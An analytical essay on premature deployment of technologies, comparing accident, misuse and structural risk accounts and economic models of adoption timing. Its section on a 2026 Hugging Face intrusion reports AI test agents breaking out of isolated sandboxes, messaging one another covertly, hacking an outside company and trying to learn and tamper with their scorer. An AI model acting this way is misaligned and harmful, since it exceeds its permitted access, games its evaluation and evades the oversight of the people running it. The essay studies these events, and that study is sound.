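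In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill considered lock-in one of the greatest dangers of the coming centuries. AI systems can be copied exactly and don't die, so a ruler could use them to enforce one set of values indefinitely. MacAskill favoured a "long reflection", a safe and stable period, possibly lasting centuries, in which people could work out what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. He recognised that this would require locking in some institutions, such as free speech, to prevent a more complete lock-in.

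In his review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson points out that values could become fixed in two ways. One power could take over and impose its values, or free competition could gradually make the most successful values universal. MacAskill wanted institutions strong enough to restrain competition, but Hanson thinks they would make the first danger worse, because a body that could stop countries from outgrowing one another might also be able to stop them from disagreeing. He expects values to converge much faster under such a body than under competition.

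Hanson also doubts that deliberation has done much to change values, or that immortality would keep them stable. Cities, nations and firms can outlive any of their members, yet their values often change greatly. These objections are fair against a single global institution but weaker against more modest ways of gaining time, such as a national law that limits face recognition for five years and then expires. Other countries can try something different and compare the results.

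Assadi takes value erosion seriously but has similar worries about world government. A global tyranny would have no rivals to copy or fall behind, so it might last much longer than a national one. He thinks cooperation between independent powers is a more promising way to restrain competition. He also suspects that value erosion may be hard to prevent at all. It is most worrying if competition determines history whatever leaders decide, but then the decisions of people who want to prevent it may not matter much either.

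Growth may also improve values. The economist Benjamin Friedman argued in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that people tend to become more tolerant, more generous to the poor and more attached to democracy when their living standards rise, while stagnation often has the opposite effect. He acknowledged exceptions, notably the Great Depression, when the United States greatly expanded help for the poor. If he is broadly right, a policy that slowed growth to protect values could weaken some of them. But the benefit depends on ordinary people sharing in the growth, which Kulveit and colleagues fear would stop.

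In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) proposes aiming for "viatopia", a position from which people can keep improving their values without choosing a final set now. It would have a very low risk of permanent catastrophe, room for many moral views, and thoughtful ways of making major decisions. He uses a calculation to explain why reaching it could matter so much. If humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and a surviving world would be only 10 per cent as good as it could be, removing every threat to survival would gain 2 per cent of the best possible value (0.2 × 0.1), while making a surviving world as good as possible would gain 72 per cent (0.8 × 0.9).

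The calculation compares the value of solving each problem completely, but MacAskill concedes that improving the quality of the future may be much harder than preventing a catastrophe. It also measures the value of whole civilisations on a single scale, which many philosophers would reject. Viatopia remains more a description than a plan. Even without accepting the calculation, a government can still prefer policies that leave its successors free to change course, especially when a new technology has given it power over people who have not yet had time to decide what they think.

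## Comparison with accident-centred and misuse-centred accounts

Most writing on technological risk locates the main danger either in accidents, where systems behave in ways nobody intended, or in misuse, where people use technology to do harm. Yet people could lose their influence over economies and governments without any system malfunctioning or anybody meaning them harm. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) described the division into accidents and misuse as the prevailing approach to AI, and argued that it misses harms that arise from incentives and relations among many actors. Premature deployment differs from all three categories because it concerns when people adopt a technology and what they know at the time.

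### Accidents

The best-known accident-centred account is the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which argues that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly triggers the next, leaving little time to stop a failure from spreading. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and a university is complex but loosely coupled, because a problem in one department can last for weeks without closing another.

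During the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a maintenance tag covered some indicator lights, and the operators did not notice that a critical valve was closed. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses this detail to show how small things can combine. Testing the valve and the lights separately would not have revealed the problem. A system with 100 components has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so engineers can test every component and still miss the combination that fails.

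Perrow doubted that extra safety equipment would solve this, since each new device adds more interactions, and he recommended giving up nuclear power. Hendrycks and colleagues are more hopeful. They point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are also complex and hazardous but have avoided catastrophes. They credit this record to organisations where staff treat safety as a goal and can report problems without fear. They advise developers to accept that some accidents will happen and concentrate on keeping them small.

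AI systems can behave in unintended ways even when their engineers understand the task well. OpenAI researchers tried to train a model to write helpful, uplifting text, but a mistake during a code clean-up reversed the sign of the reward, and the model learned overnight to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, points out that accidents also happen without AI, so AI makes matters worse only if it causes more accidental harm than whatever it replaces. That could happen if companies choose AI because it is cheap, even though it makes more mistakes than people do. It could also happen if AI makes fewer mistakes but so many services depend on it that each failure is much larger.

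### Misuse

In March 1995 members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring about 5,800. The agent worked as its makers intended. People who study misuse therefore ask who might want to do harm and how they could obtain the means. They usually propose restricting access to dangerous technology, punishing those who abuse it and building defences.

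Misuse is hardest to prevent when the same technology has good uses. In 2022 researchers took an AI system for discovering drugs and changed its scoring to favour toxic molecules. Within six hours it had proposed 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Someone would still have to make and spread a substance to use it as a weapon, but a small change to a medical tool was enough to produce one that could help people design poisons.

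### Structural risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that both accounts focus on the last step before the harm. One of their examples is the European railway system of 1914. Armies relied on interlocking timetables, so governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped to cause and widen the First World War, even though the trains ran as their engineers intended and nobody had to misuse them. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

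Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare their approach to asking why a slope became so steep rather than what set off the avalanche. If a hundred skiers cross a dangerous slope every day, stopping one of them does little to prevent an avalanche. Zwetsloot and Dafoe look at how a technology changes people's incentives and how existing incentives affect the way people build and use it.

The second kind of influence can produce what looks like an ordinary accident. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and felt pressure to impress a new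 chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

Some later writers treated structural risk as a third category beside accidents and misuse. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post by Whittlestone and a colleague, explains that structure is a way of looking at any risk. The Uber crash was partly an accident and partly a result of bad incentives, so it makes more sense to ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk than what percentage of AI risk is structural. One of the two later went further in the comments, calling the categories mostly an unnecessary abstraction because harm often comes from a mixture of malice, incompetence and incentives.

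### How premature deployment differs

A deployment can be premature whether or not the technology malfunctions or anyone intends harm. Deploying too early can lead to an accident if engineers have not yet tested how the parts interact. It can make misuse easier if a seller releases a product before anyone can screen its buyers. It can also cause structural harm if an industry comes to depend on a technology before governments have written rules for it.

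| Account | Question | Cause | Who is responsible | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident-centred | Why did the system do something nobody intended? | Faults, complexity and tight coupling | Designers and operators | Better engineering, training and investigation |
| Misuse-centred | Who wanted to do harm, and how did they get the means? | Ill intent combined with access | The attacker, and sometimes the supplier | Restricted access, punishment and defences |
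| Structural | What pushed competent, well-meaning people towards a harmful choice? | Incentives and relations among many actors | Often no single party | Laws, treaties and shared standards |
| Premature deployment | What did people not yet know or have in place, and would waiting have supplied it? | Use that outran knowledge and safeguards | Whoever decided when and how widely to use it | Conditions to meet before wider use |

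Premature deployment overlaps most with structural risk, since competition is a common reason for moving too early. But Europe's railways were decades old in 1914 and engineers understood them well, so any part they played in the war was structural without being premature. The British Post Office, on the other hand, had no rival about to introduce a competing system, yet it kept using Horizon's figures against postmasters without proper safeguards. It had other incentives, such as recovering money.

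### Two classifications of AI risk

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort large-scale harms from AI by asking about the people who created the technology. A "no" to any of these questions ends the process:

1. Is one unified group mainly accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did its creators expect it to have a major effect on society? If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected".
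3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend to harm anyone? If not, it is Type 4, wilful indifference.
5. Were they acting for a state? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponisation. If they were, it is Type 6, state weaponisation.

The 2010 "flash crash" is an example of Type 1. Trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off American share prices within minutes, though no single company caused it.

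Premature deployment fits most naturally into Types 2 and 3. To illustrate Type 2, Critch and Russell imagine a chatbot that advises people about stress. A six-month trial goes well, the developers put a free version online, and more than half of people in their twenties start using it. It often tells them to get some distance from whatever is causing their stress. Trial participants treated this as a passing thought, but now friends receive the same advice, and whole groups leave their jobs or colleges together. The trial could not have revealed this effect because it recruited individuals rather than groups of friends. In a Type 3 story, an email assistant learns that it gets better feedback when it makes users nervous about their correspondents. Years later, its creators wish they had asked users how they felt.

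The other types can involve premature deployment too. A company that knows about a danger and releases anyway belongs in Type 4, and a criminal may exploit a product that reached the market without safeguards. But none of the tree's questions concerns timing. If two companies build the same chatbot with the same expectations, and only one delays release for a trial on groups of friends, any harms the two products later cause receive the same label. The tree also depends on what the creators expected, which outsiders may never discover. Critch and Russell themselves warn that a classification can cover every case without being useful, such as one based on whether the day of the month is a prime number.

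Hendrycks and colleagues divide AI risks into four categories, each with its own type of cause: malicious use (intentional), the AI race (structural), organisational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal, meaning that the danger comes from the AI system's own goals). Premature deployment appears in the second and third. Under the AI race, competition pushes companies to release unsafe systems, and their ideal is to spend years testing and absorbing each generation before starting work on the next. Under organisational risks, they recommend slow rollouts because people often take years to discover serious flaws. Premature deployment would also be connected with the fourth category if a company released a system with dangerous goals before anyone could detect them.

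The paper by Hendrycks and colleagues includes leaded petrol, asbestos, thalidomide, CFCs and social media among its examples of harms discovered late, and presents them all as things people first thought safe. This is fair for CFCs but misleading for leaded petrol, which scientists warned against almost from the start. It also uses Chernobyl to show that disasters happen without competitive pressure. The plant had no commercial rival, but production quotas put its operators under another kind of pressure.

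Premature deployment fits more easily into the framework of *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), which divides risks into misuse, misalignment (systems pursuing goals that people did not intend) and systemic effects. The paper also lists "risk amplifiers", such as races, accidents and corporate indifference, which make every kind of risk more likely or more severe. Premature deployment seems to work in much the same way.

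### Does "accident" hide negligence?

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger rejects the choice between accident and misuse. He argues that "accident" suggests a harm nobody could have foreseen, which lets developers escape blame when they should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain who wanted the result. He thinks most of the danger comes from people willing to accept some risk of catastrophe in return for a large personal benefit. He expects negligent or reckless deployment to be the default for any technology that could have large externalities, unless it is regulated.

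Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that people readily blame companies for accidents involving their products, as with the 737 MAX. He thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation did anything wrong. Krueger called this a good point but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, wanted to keep some word for disasters that developers did not intend, because newcomers to the subject often assume that any AI catastrophe must be deliberate.

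Much of this dispute is about the connotations of a word. Krueger and a commenter on Whittlestone's post both mention a more precise scale from criminal law. It runs from intent, through oblique intent (a side effect the person knew would follow), recklessness (a risk the person knew about) and negligence (a risk the person should have known about), to accident (a risk the person could not have known about). Premature deployment can be anything from a blameless accident to recklessness, depending on what the people in charge knew and could have found out. Calling a deployment premature therefore directs attention to the evidence needed to decide who deserves blame, but doesn't settle the question.

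### The 737 MAX and leaded petrol

The 737 MAX crashes were accidents in the ordinary sense, because the aircraft's software did something nobody wanted. They were not misuse, since nobody at Boeing wanted a crash. Competition with Airbus and the regulator's dependence on Boeing's own staff provide a structural explanation. Premature deployment adds most to the explanation of the second crash, because by then the regulator expected more crashes without a fix. Grounding the fleet until Boeing repaired the software would have prevented that crash, even with the industry's incentives unchanged.

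Leaded petrol fits the accident-centred account badly. The deaths of factory workers in 1924 were accidents, but the lead from car exhausts was a normal result of using the product. It was not misuse either, because the sellers wanted to stop engine knock and make money, and poisoning people was a side effect. A structural cause, the industry's control over research, explains the harm better. Resuming sales in 1926 was also premature, because officials allowed it without waiting for independent research.

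A deployment does not stay premature forever. By the last years of leaded petrol, scientists had understood the harm for decades, so waiting for more knowledge would have been pointless. Executives who knowingly sell a poisonous product are much closer to oblique intent than to ignorance.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which its models had never solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company left out many of the safeguards on its released products because it wanted to find out what the models could do. OpenAI relied largely on isolation. Each agent, a model that acts by itself over many steps, was supposed to work in a sealed virtual computer without internet access.

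The isolation failed. Agents found an unauthorised way to leave one another messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 16 July Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. On 20 July OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own tests, and it announced this the next day.

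Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. Their report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary of it, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. Judging by their written reasoning, their most common aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Many already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the scorer would reject it because they had cheated, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

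OpenAI had missed earlier signs. One of its teams noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged similar activity, and the staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI closed some of the gaps, then resumed testing.

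An accident-centred account fits these events well. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they got through by combining several flaws, some previously unknown. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded its models for similar cheating. The natural remedy is to trace such causes, and The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to do so after serious incidents. A misuse-centred account fits them poorly; The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as strongly believing that there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

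A structural explanation would need evidence that competition led OpenAI to test with too few precautions. Such an effect is plausible, but the independent investigators had agreed to study only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and OpenAI's own account focuses on training, monitoring and security. In Critch and Russell's scheme, the incident is probably a small example of Type 2, which includes laboratory leaks.

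The strongest evidence of prematurity is that OpenAI did not use a safeguard it already had. It monitored the written reasoning of many models in training and in internal coding work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had by then used its investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, and the outside investigators did not assess its safeguards.

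### Does a test count as deployment?

OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible for the attack and did not intend to, so it had not deployed the model in the usual sense. Critics of early release also want developers to do testing. If every test counted as deployment, no developer could learn enough to deploy anything.

A test can harm people who have no part in it. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, although nobody had used the anthrax as a weapon. Unlike volunteers in a drug trial, Hugging Face had not agreed to the test and did not know it was taking place.

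Asking whom a system could reach if its containment failed is therefore more useful than asking whether a company calls its use a test. Running one agent on a computer with no outside connection would not be premature deployment. But the safeguards did not justify running more than a thousand persistent hacking agents, with no monitoring of their reasoning, behind a barrier that earlier agents had already crossed. OpenAI now seems to take a similar view of internal use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November the company was monitoring most internal and external uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools.

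Later events suggest that waiting would have reduced the danger but not removed it. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent escaped from its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. In a lawsuit described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that staff took another two hours to stop the run. If so, two months of work had made detection much faster but had not made containment reliable.

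### Is "premature" only a verdict of hindsight?

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026) reports that he called the hack "entirely foreseeable". The suit also alleges at least 80 other cyber incidents, though IBTimes UK cautions that this does not mean 80 successful attacks and that no court has tested the claims. OpenAI described the early signs differently in two documents published on the same day. Its technical report, as quoted by Axios, said that with the benefit of hindsight they "could have triggered an earlier response", while its public summary said they "should have".

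After a disaster, investigators know which of many warnings was the important one, but people hearing those warnings beforehand do not. Suppose 10 in every 100 new technologies do serious harm, and credible warnings precede 8 of those 10 and 18 of the 90 harmless ones. A historian who studies only the disasters will find that people had warned of 80 per cent of them, and may conclude that they were easy to foresee. But of the 26 technologies that people warned about, only 8, or 31 per cent, will turn out to be harmful.

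The delay test on its own is vulnerable to the objection that it relies on hindsight, because it compares what happened with what people could have done once they knew more. Under this test, the adoption of CFCs counts as premature, because adopting them later, with today's knowledge, would have avoided most of the damage to the ozone layer. Yet nobody in 1928 had reason to suspect the danger, so it would be unfair to call the decision premature.

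A fair judgement of whether a deployment was premature must rest only on what the people in charge knew or could have found out with reasonable effort. The shoe-fitting X-ray machine, leaded petrol and the 737 MAX still count as premature by this standard. In each case, an obvious next step would have supplied the missing knowledge or safeguard, and nobody took it in time.

The Hugging Face case is a little harder to judge, because OpenAI has not shown how many similar alerts its staff had correctly dismissed. If they dealt with hundreds of false alarms a month, the decision on 27 June is easier to excuse. Restarting the tests in July is harder to defend, since by then agents had caused an outage and some employees had known about the unauthorised messages for over a month. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board. That may clear them of recklessness,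 but it is also a sign that the company lacked a way to pass on warnings.

### A shared cause or a rival account?

Another criticism is that premature deployment does not compete with the other accounts. It appears to be one link in a causal chain that they already describe. For example, a race leads a company to release a system too early, and the system then malfunctions or falls into the hands of a criminal.

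Assigning each disaster to a single account would often be artificial. Bales argues that different harms from AI could make one another worse, and an early release could contribute to several of them at once. Premature deployment is better understood as a shared cause of many accidents, misuses and structural harms.

If premature deployment caused a harm, adopting the same technology later, with better knowledge or safeguards, should reduce that harm even if people's motives and incentives do not change. Perrow's theory predicts that waiting will do little for a system that is dangerously complex by design, unless engineers use the time to simplify it or slow the spread of failures. Where these predictions conflict, accident records could help decide between them, because similar accidents should become rarer as operators gain experience if the main problem is immaturity, but should continue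 for as long as the design is in use if it is complexity.

### When delay would reduce misuse

Delay reduces misuse when defenders can use the time better than attackers can. A software company that learns of a weakness before the public does can repair it. If an AI model is very good at finding such weaknesses, giving it to defenders some months before everyone else could prevent many attacks. The benefit depends on how long the advantage lasts. OpenAI expects that other models, including some that anyone can download, will soon match the abilities of those in the July incident, so one company's delay may give defenders only a short time.

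Waiting can also make misuse more dangerous, because other technologies keep improving. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of making synthetic genes halves about every 15 months, which would reduce it to a sixteenth in five years. If a company waits those five years to release an AI model that could help people design pathogens, and does nothing else, many more people will be able to afford the equipment to use its advice. But the delay could be very valuable if governments use it to require gene suppliers to screen their orders.

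The effect of a delay also depends on what developers do during it. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current methods of making AI systems do what their users want would probably increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that faithfully pursues its operator's goals is more useful to a would-be dictator than an unreliable one, which may not follow his plan. Because a powerful system that nobody can control could also be catastrophic, they do not conclude that developers should leave systems unreliable. They recommend work that need not make this trade-off worse, such as making systems harder to manipulate, controlling what they can do and, above all, improving governance. A company that used a year's delay only to make its model more obedient might reduce accidents but also make the model more useful to criminals.

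## How long to wait when harms are uncertain

Economists treat the timing of a deployment as a choice between acting on what is known now and keeping the freedom to act later, when more is known. Their answers range from decades of caution to immediate adoption, mostly because they make different assumptions about how people discover harm and whether they can then reverse the deployment.

### The value of keeping an option open

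In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) asked when to develop a wild area if nobody yet knows what it is worth undeveloped. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Suppose a government could flood a valley for a dam that would bring benefits worth 60 in each of two periods. Nobody could restore the valley afterwards. Left alone, the valley is worth 30 in the first period. In the second, it is worth either 140 if its plants yield a valuable drug or nothing if they don't, with equal probability.

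If the government has to make a permanent choice now, it should build the dam, which is worth 120, because the valley is worth 30 + 70 = 100 on average. If it can wait one period and learn whether the drug exists, it gets 30 in the first period, then keeps the valley if the drug exists and builds the dam if it doesn't. Waiting is worth 30 + ½ × 140 + ½ × 60 = 130, more than either permanent choice.

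The prospect of learning raises the value of an intact valley from 100 to 130, a gain of 30 that economists call the quasi-option value. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) explains that developing immediately makes sense only if its advantage over never developing (here 20) exceeds the quasi-option value plus any gain from being able to develop later without new information. That second gain is zero here, because a government that learned nothing would keep the valley.

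The government in this example is risk-neutral, so it compares average outcomes. Waiting does well on that measure because it leaves two choices open, but only if the information arrives in time. If the chance of learning about the drug in time is q, waiting is worth 100 + 30q, which is more than the dam is worth only if q is more than two-thirds. If nobody does the research, as with leaded petrol in the 1920s, q stays close to zero and a longer pause has little value.

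Waiting can also have irreversible effects, because if a government postpones cuts in greenhouse gases until it knows more, warming builds up in the meantime. The option value may be small compared with other uncertainties. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than the uncertainty about how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

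### When time reveals the danger

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) applied this reasoning to a technology, such as generative AI, that could spread through the whole economy. In their model, each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be dangerous. If it is dangerous, a disaster eventually strikes, and every sector still using it suffers damage each year from then on. Only some sectors can switch back to the old technology.

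| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the paper's example |
|---|---|---|
| Q_O, Q_N | Quality of the old and new technologies | Equal at the start |
| g_O, g_N | Yearly growth of each quality | 2%, and 2.6% or 3.8% |
| α | Output from the new technology per unit of its quality | 1 |
| D | Yearly damage after a disaster, per unit of the new technology's quality (δ in the paper) | Spread evenly from 1 to 5 across sectors |
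| μ | Current probability that the technology is dangerous | 20% at the start |
| λ | Yearly rate at which disaster strikes if it is dangerous | 0.05, or once in 20 years on average |
| η | Probability that a sector using it cannot switch back | 0.5 |
| ρ | Yearly discount rate, which reduces the weight of future output | 4% |

As long as no disaster happens, people become more confident that the technology is safe. Their belief falls at the rate

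dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

If 200 of 1,000 such technologies are dangerous, disasters will have exposed about 126 of the 200 after 20 years. Of the 874 that still look safe, 74 are dangerous, so the probability that any one of them is dangerous has fallen from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent.

A planner who wants the most output, net of damage, should move a sector to the new technology once

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

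The left side is the extra output this year. On the right, μλη is the yearly rate at which a disaster strikes and traps the sector. The bracket is the present value of a trapped sector's loss, which is the output it would have had from the old technology plus the amount by which damage exceeds its output from the new one.

Rearranging this gives a threshold, L, and the planner adopts the technology in every sector where D is below it:

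L = α + (ρ − g_N) × [(α − Q_O/Q_N)/(μλη) − (Q_O/Q_N)/(ρ − g_O)]

Because D is spread evenly from 1 to 5, the share of sectors that should adopt is (L − 1)/4, limited to between 0 and 1.

At the start the new technology is no better than the old, so no sector should take the risk. With growth of 2.6 per cent, the first sectors should adopt it after about 18 years. After 20 years L is 1.13, so about 3 per cent of sectors should be using it. After 40 years the technology is 27 per cent better than the old, the probability of danger has fallen to about 3 per cent, and L has reached 4.1, so about 78 per cent of sectors should be using it. The last sectors should adopt it about three years later.

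These figures are very sensitive to the inputs. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the initial probability of 20 per cent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser harms as well. If the initial probability were 5 per cent, the formula would put adoption after 20 years at 68 per cent instead of 3 per cent. The formula is more useful for identifying which facts matter than for setting a date.

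### Why faster growth can justify slower adoption

If the new technology grows by 3.8 per cent a year rather than 2.6 per cent, adoption should begin sooner, after about nine years, but then spread more slowly. The new technology overtakes the old one quickly, which justifies using it in the safest sectors. From about year 22, the optimal share is lower than with 2.6 per cent growth. It is about 30 per cent after 40 years and does not reach 100 per cent until about year 59.

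Consider a sector with D = 3 in year 40, and count the old technology's output that year as 1. With 2.6 per cent growth, the new technology adds 0.27 and the expected loss from a disaster is 0.19, so the sector should adopt it. With 3.8 per cent growth, it adds 1.05 but the expected loss is 1.72, so the sector should wait. Faster growth makes the gain about four times as large, but the expected loss about nine times as large.

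The loss grows more because damage is proportional to the technology's capabilities and continues forever in a trapped sector. If a planner discounts the future at 4 per cent a year and the damage grows by 3.8 per cent a year, a permanent loss counts as much as 500 years of damage at its present size (1/(0.04 − 0.038)). If the damage grows by 2.6 per cent a year, the loss counts as much as 71 years of damage. Most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology also lie in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices only a small part of them.

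This result depends on a discount rate only slightly above the growth rate. At a discount rate of 6 per cent, with everything else unchanged, the optimal share after 20 years would be about 27 per cent for the slower technology and 69 per cent for the faster one. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that faster growth speeds up adoption in sectors where damage would be smaller than output. The case for slower adoption of faster-improving technologies therefore applies to severe, lasting harms that increase as the technology improves. An AI system that writes more convincing disinformation each year could cause such harm, but one that makes occasional billing errors probably wouldn't.

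### Firms that bear only part of the damage

Firms in the model use the same rule as the planner but count only the damage they would suffer themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with firms that bear the square root of D, so a firm in a sector with damage of 4 counts only 2. Putting their values into the formulas gives these shares of sectors using the technology:

| Year | Optimal, 2.6% growth | Firms' choice, 2.6% growth | Optimal, 3.8% growth | Firms' choice, 3.8% growth |
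|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 3% | 7% | 5% | 12% |
| 30 | 29% | 92% | 14% | 37% |
| 40 | 78% | 100% | 30% | 97% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 58% | 100% |

The gap is small at first because the earliest adopters are in sectors where firms bear nearly all the damage. It widens when the technology reaches sectors where most of the damage falls on others. Someone who looked only at the first 20 years might conclude that firms were being careful enough.

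A tax on using the technology could close the gap if it equalled the expected damage that each firm ignores. The government would need to know that damage for every sector, and a single rate would not always work. If AI-generated disinformation is profitable for social media platforms but disastrous for democracy, the platforms will be among the first to adopt at any uniform rate, when they should be among the last. For such cases, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest temporarily barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, instead favour letting a regulator require a trial in a "sandbox" before release.

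### When only use reveals the danger

With 2.6 per cent growth, Acemoglu and Lensman's planner keeps the technology out of every sector for 18 years and becomes steadily more confident in it. Waiting works this way only if evidence of danger appears without widespread use. They consider this a reasonable simplification because people can gradually recognise many possible misuses in advance, but some harms appear only with mass use.

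Environmental economists had already debated how long to wait. *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) describes work from 1984 showing that if people can learn the effects of developing an area only by developing it, they should develop at least a small part straight away. An oil company, for example, may have to drill to find out whether there is any oil.

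Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, made the same point about AI with a two-period model. A planner chooses what share of the economy uses AI in each period, x₁ and x₂. Full use brings a benefit b per period. With probability μ the technology is harmful, and full use then also causes damage d, which is larger than b. The planner discounts second-period results by a factor δ. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this before the second period is x₁, so wider use in the first period makes discovery more likely.

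Suppose first that adoption is reversible. If everyone uses the technology, the first period is worth b − μd on average. In the second period the planner stops if it was harmful and otherwise gets b. Full adoption is therefore worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

This is positive when μ is below

(1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, the cut-off is 1.9/4.9, or 39 per cent. If nobody could learn anything, it would be b/d, or 25 per cent. Between the two, the planner should accept an expected loss in the first period for the sake of what it teaches. (Gans's conference draft has d − δb in the denominator, apparently a sign error. That would put the cut-off at 61 per cent, where full adoption would lose 1.1 on average.)

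Now suppose that adoption is irreversible, so x₂ cannot be lower than x₁. Using a little more of the technology in the first period now has three effects. It brings b − μd immediately. It makes discovery more likely, which protects the part of the economy that has not yet adopted and is worth δμ(d − b)(1 − x₁). And if the planner does discover harm, more of the economy is trapped, which costs δμ(d − b)x₁. The best choice, when it lies between zero and one, is where these add up to zero:

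x₁ = ½ + (b − μd) / [2δμ(d − b)]

Full adoption is best only if μ is at most b / [d + δ(d − b)], which is 1/6.7, or about 15 per cent. If μ is between that and about 29 per cent, the planner should adopt in only part of the economy, and if it is higher, the planner should not adopt at all. The table gives the best share of the economy for first-period adoption, using the same values of b, d and δ.

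| Chance of harm | Nobody can learn | Use reveals harm, reversible | Use reveals harm, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

According to a summary in Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Gans turns the precautionary argument "on its head". This is true when adoption is reversible, but when it is irreversible, the prospect of learning makes an optimistic planner (for example, at 20 per cent) more careful and a pessimistic one (at 27 per cent) slightly bolder.

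### How people learn, and whether they can go back

The two models conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Gans gets results like Acemoglu and Lensman's when he makes their assumption that harm can be detected without anyone using the technology, for example in a laboratory. Learning is then no reason to adopt early when adoption is reversible, and when it is irreversible, even a planner who thinks the technology is probably worthwhile may have reason to wait for the laboratory results.

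For a reversible technology with a 30 per cent chance of harm and the same b, d and δ, full adoption is worth −0.2 in the first period and 0.63 in the second, or 0.43 in total. Waiting one period for laboratory tests is worth more if the tests would detect harm at least 75 per cent of the time; otherwise, immediate adoption is better.

Gans expects laboratory tests to work well for physical products and medicines, which behave much the same in the laboratory as in ordinary use. The tests work less well when a technology's effects depend on how people respond. A school can test whether a chatbot answers questions correctly, but the chatbot may take years to change how students study. Tests of medicines can miss dangers too, as they did with thalidomide.

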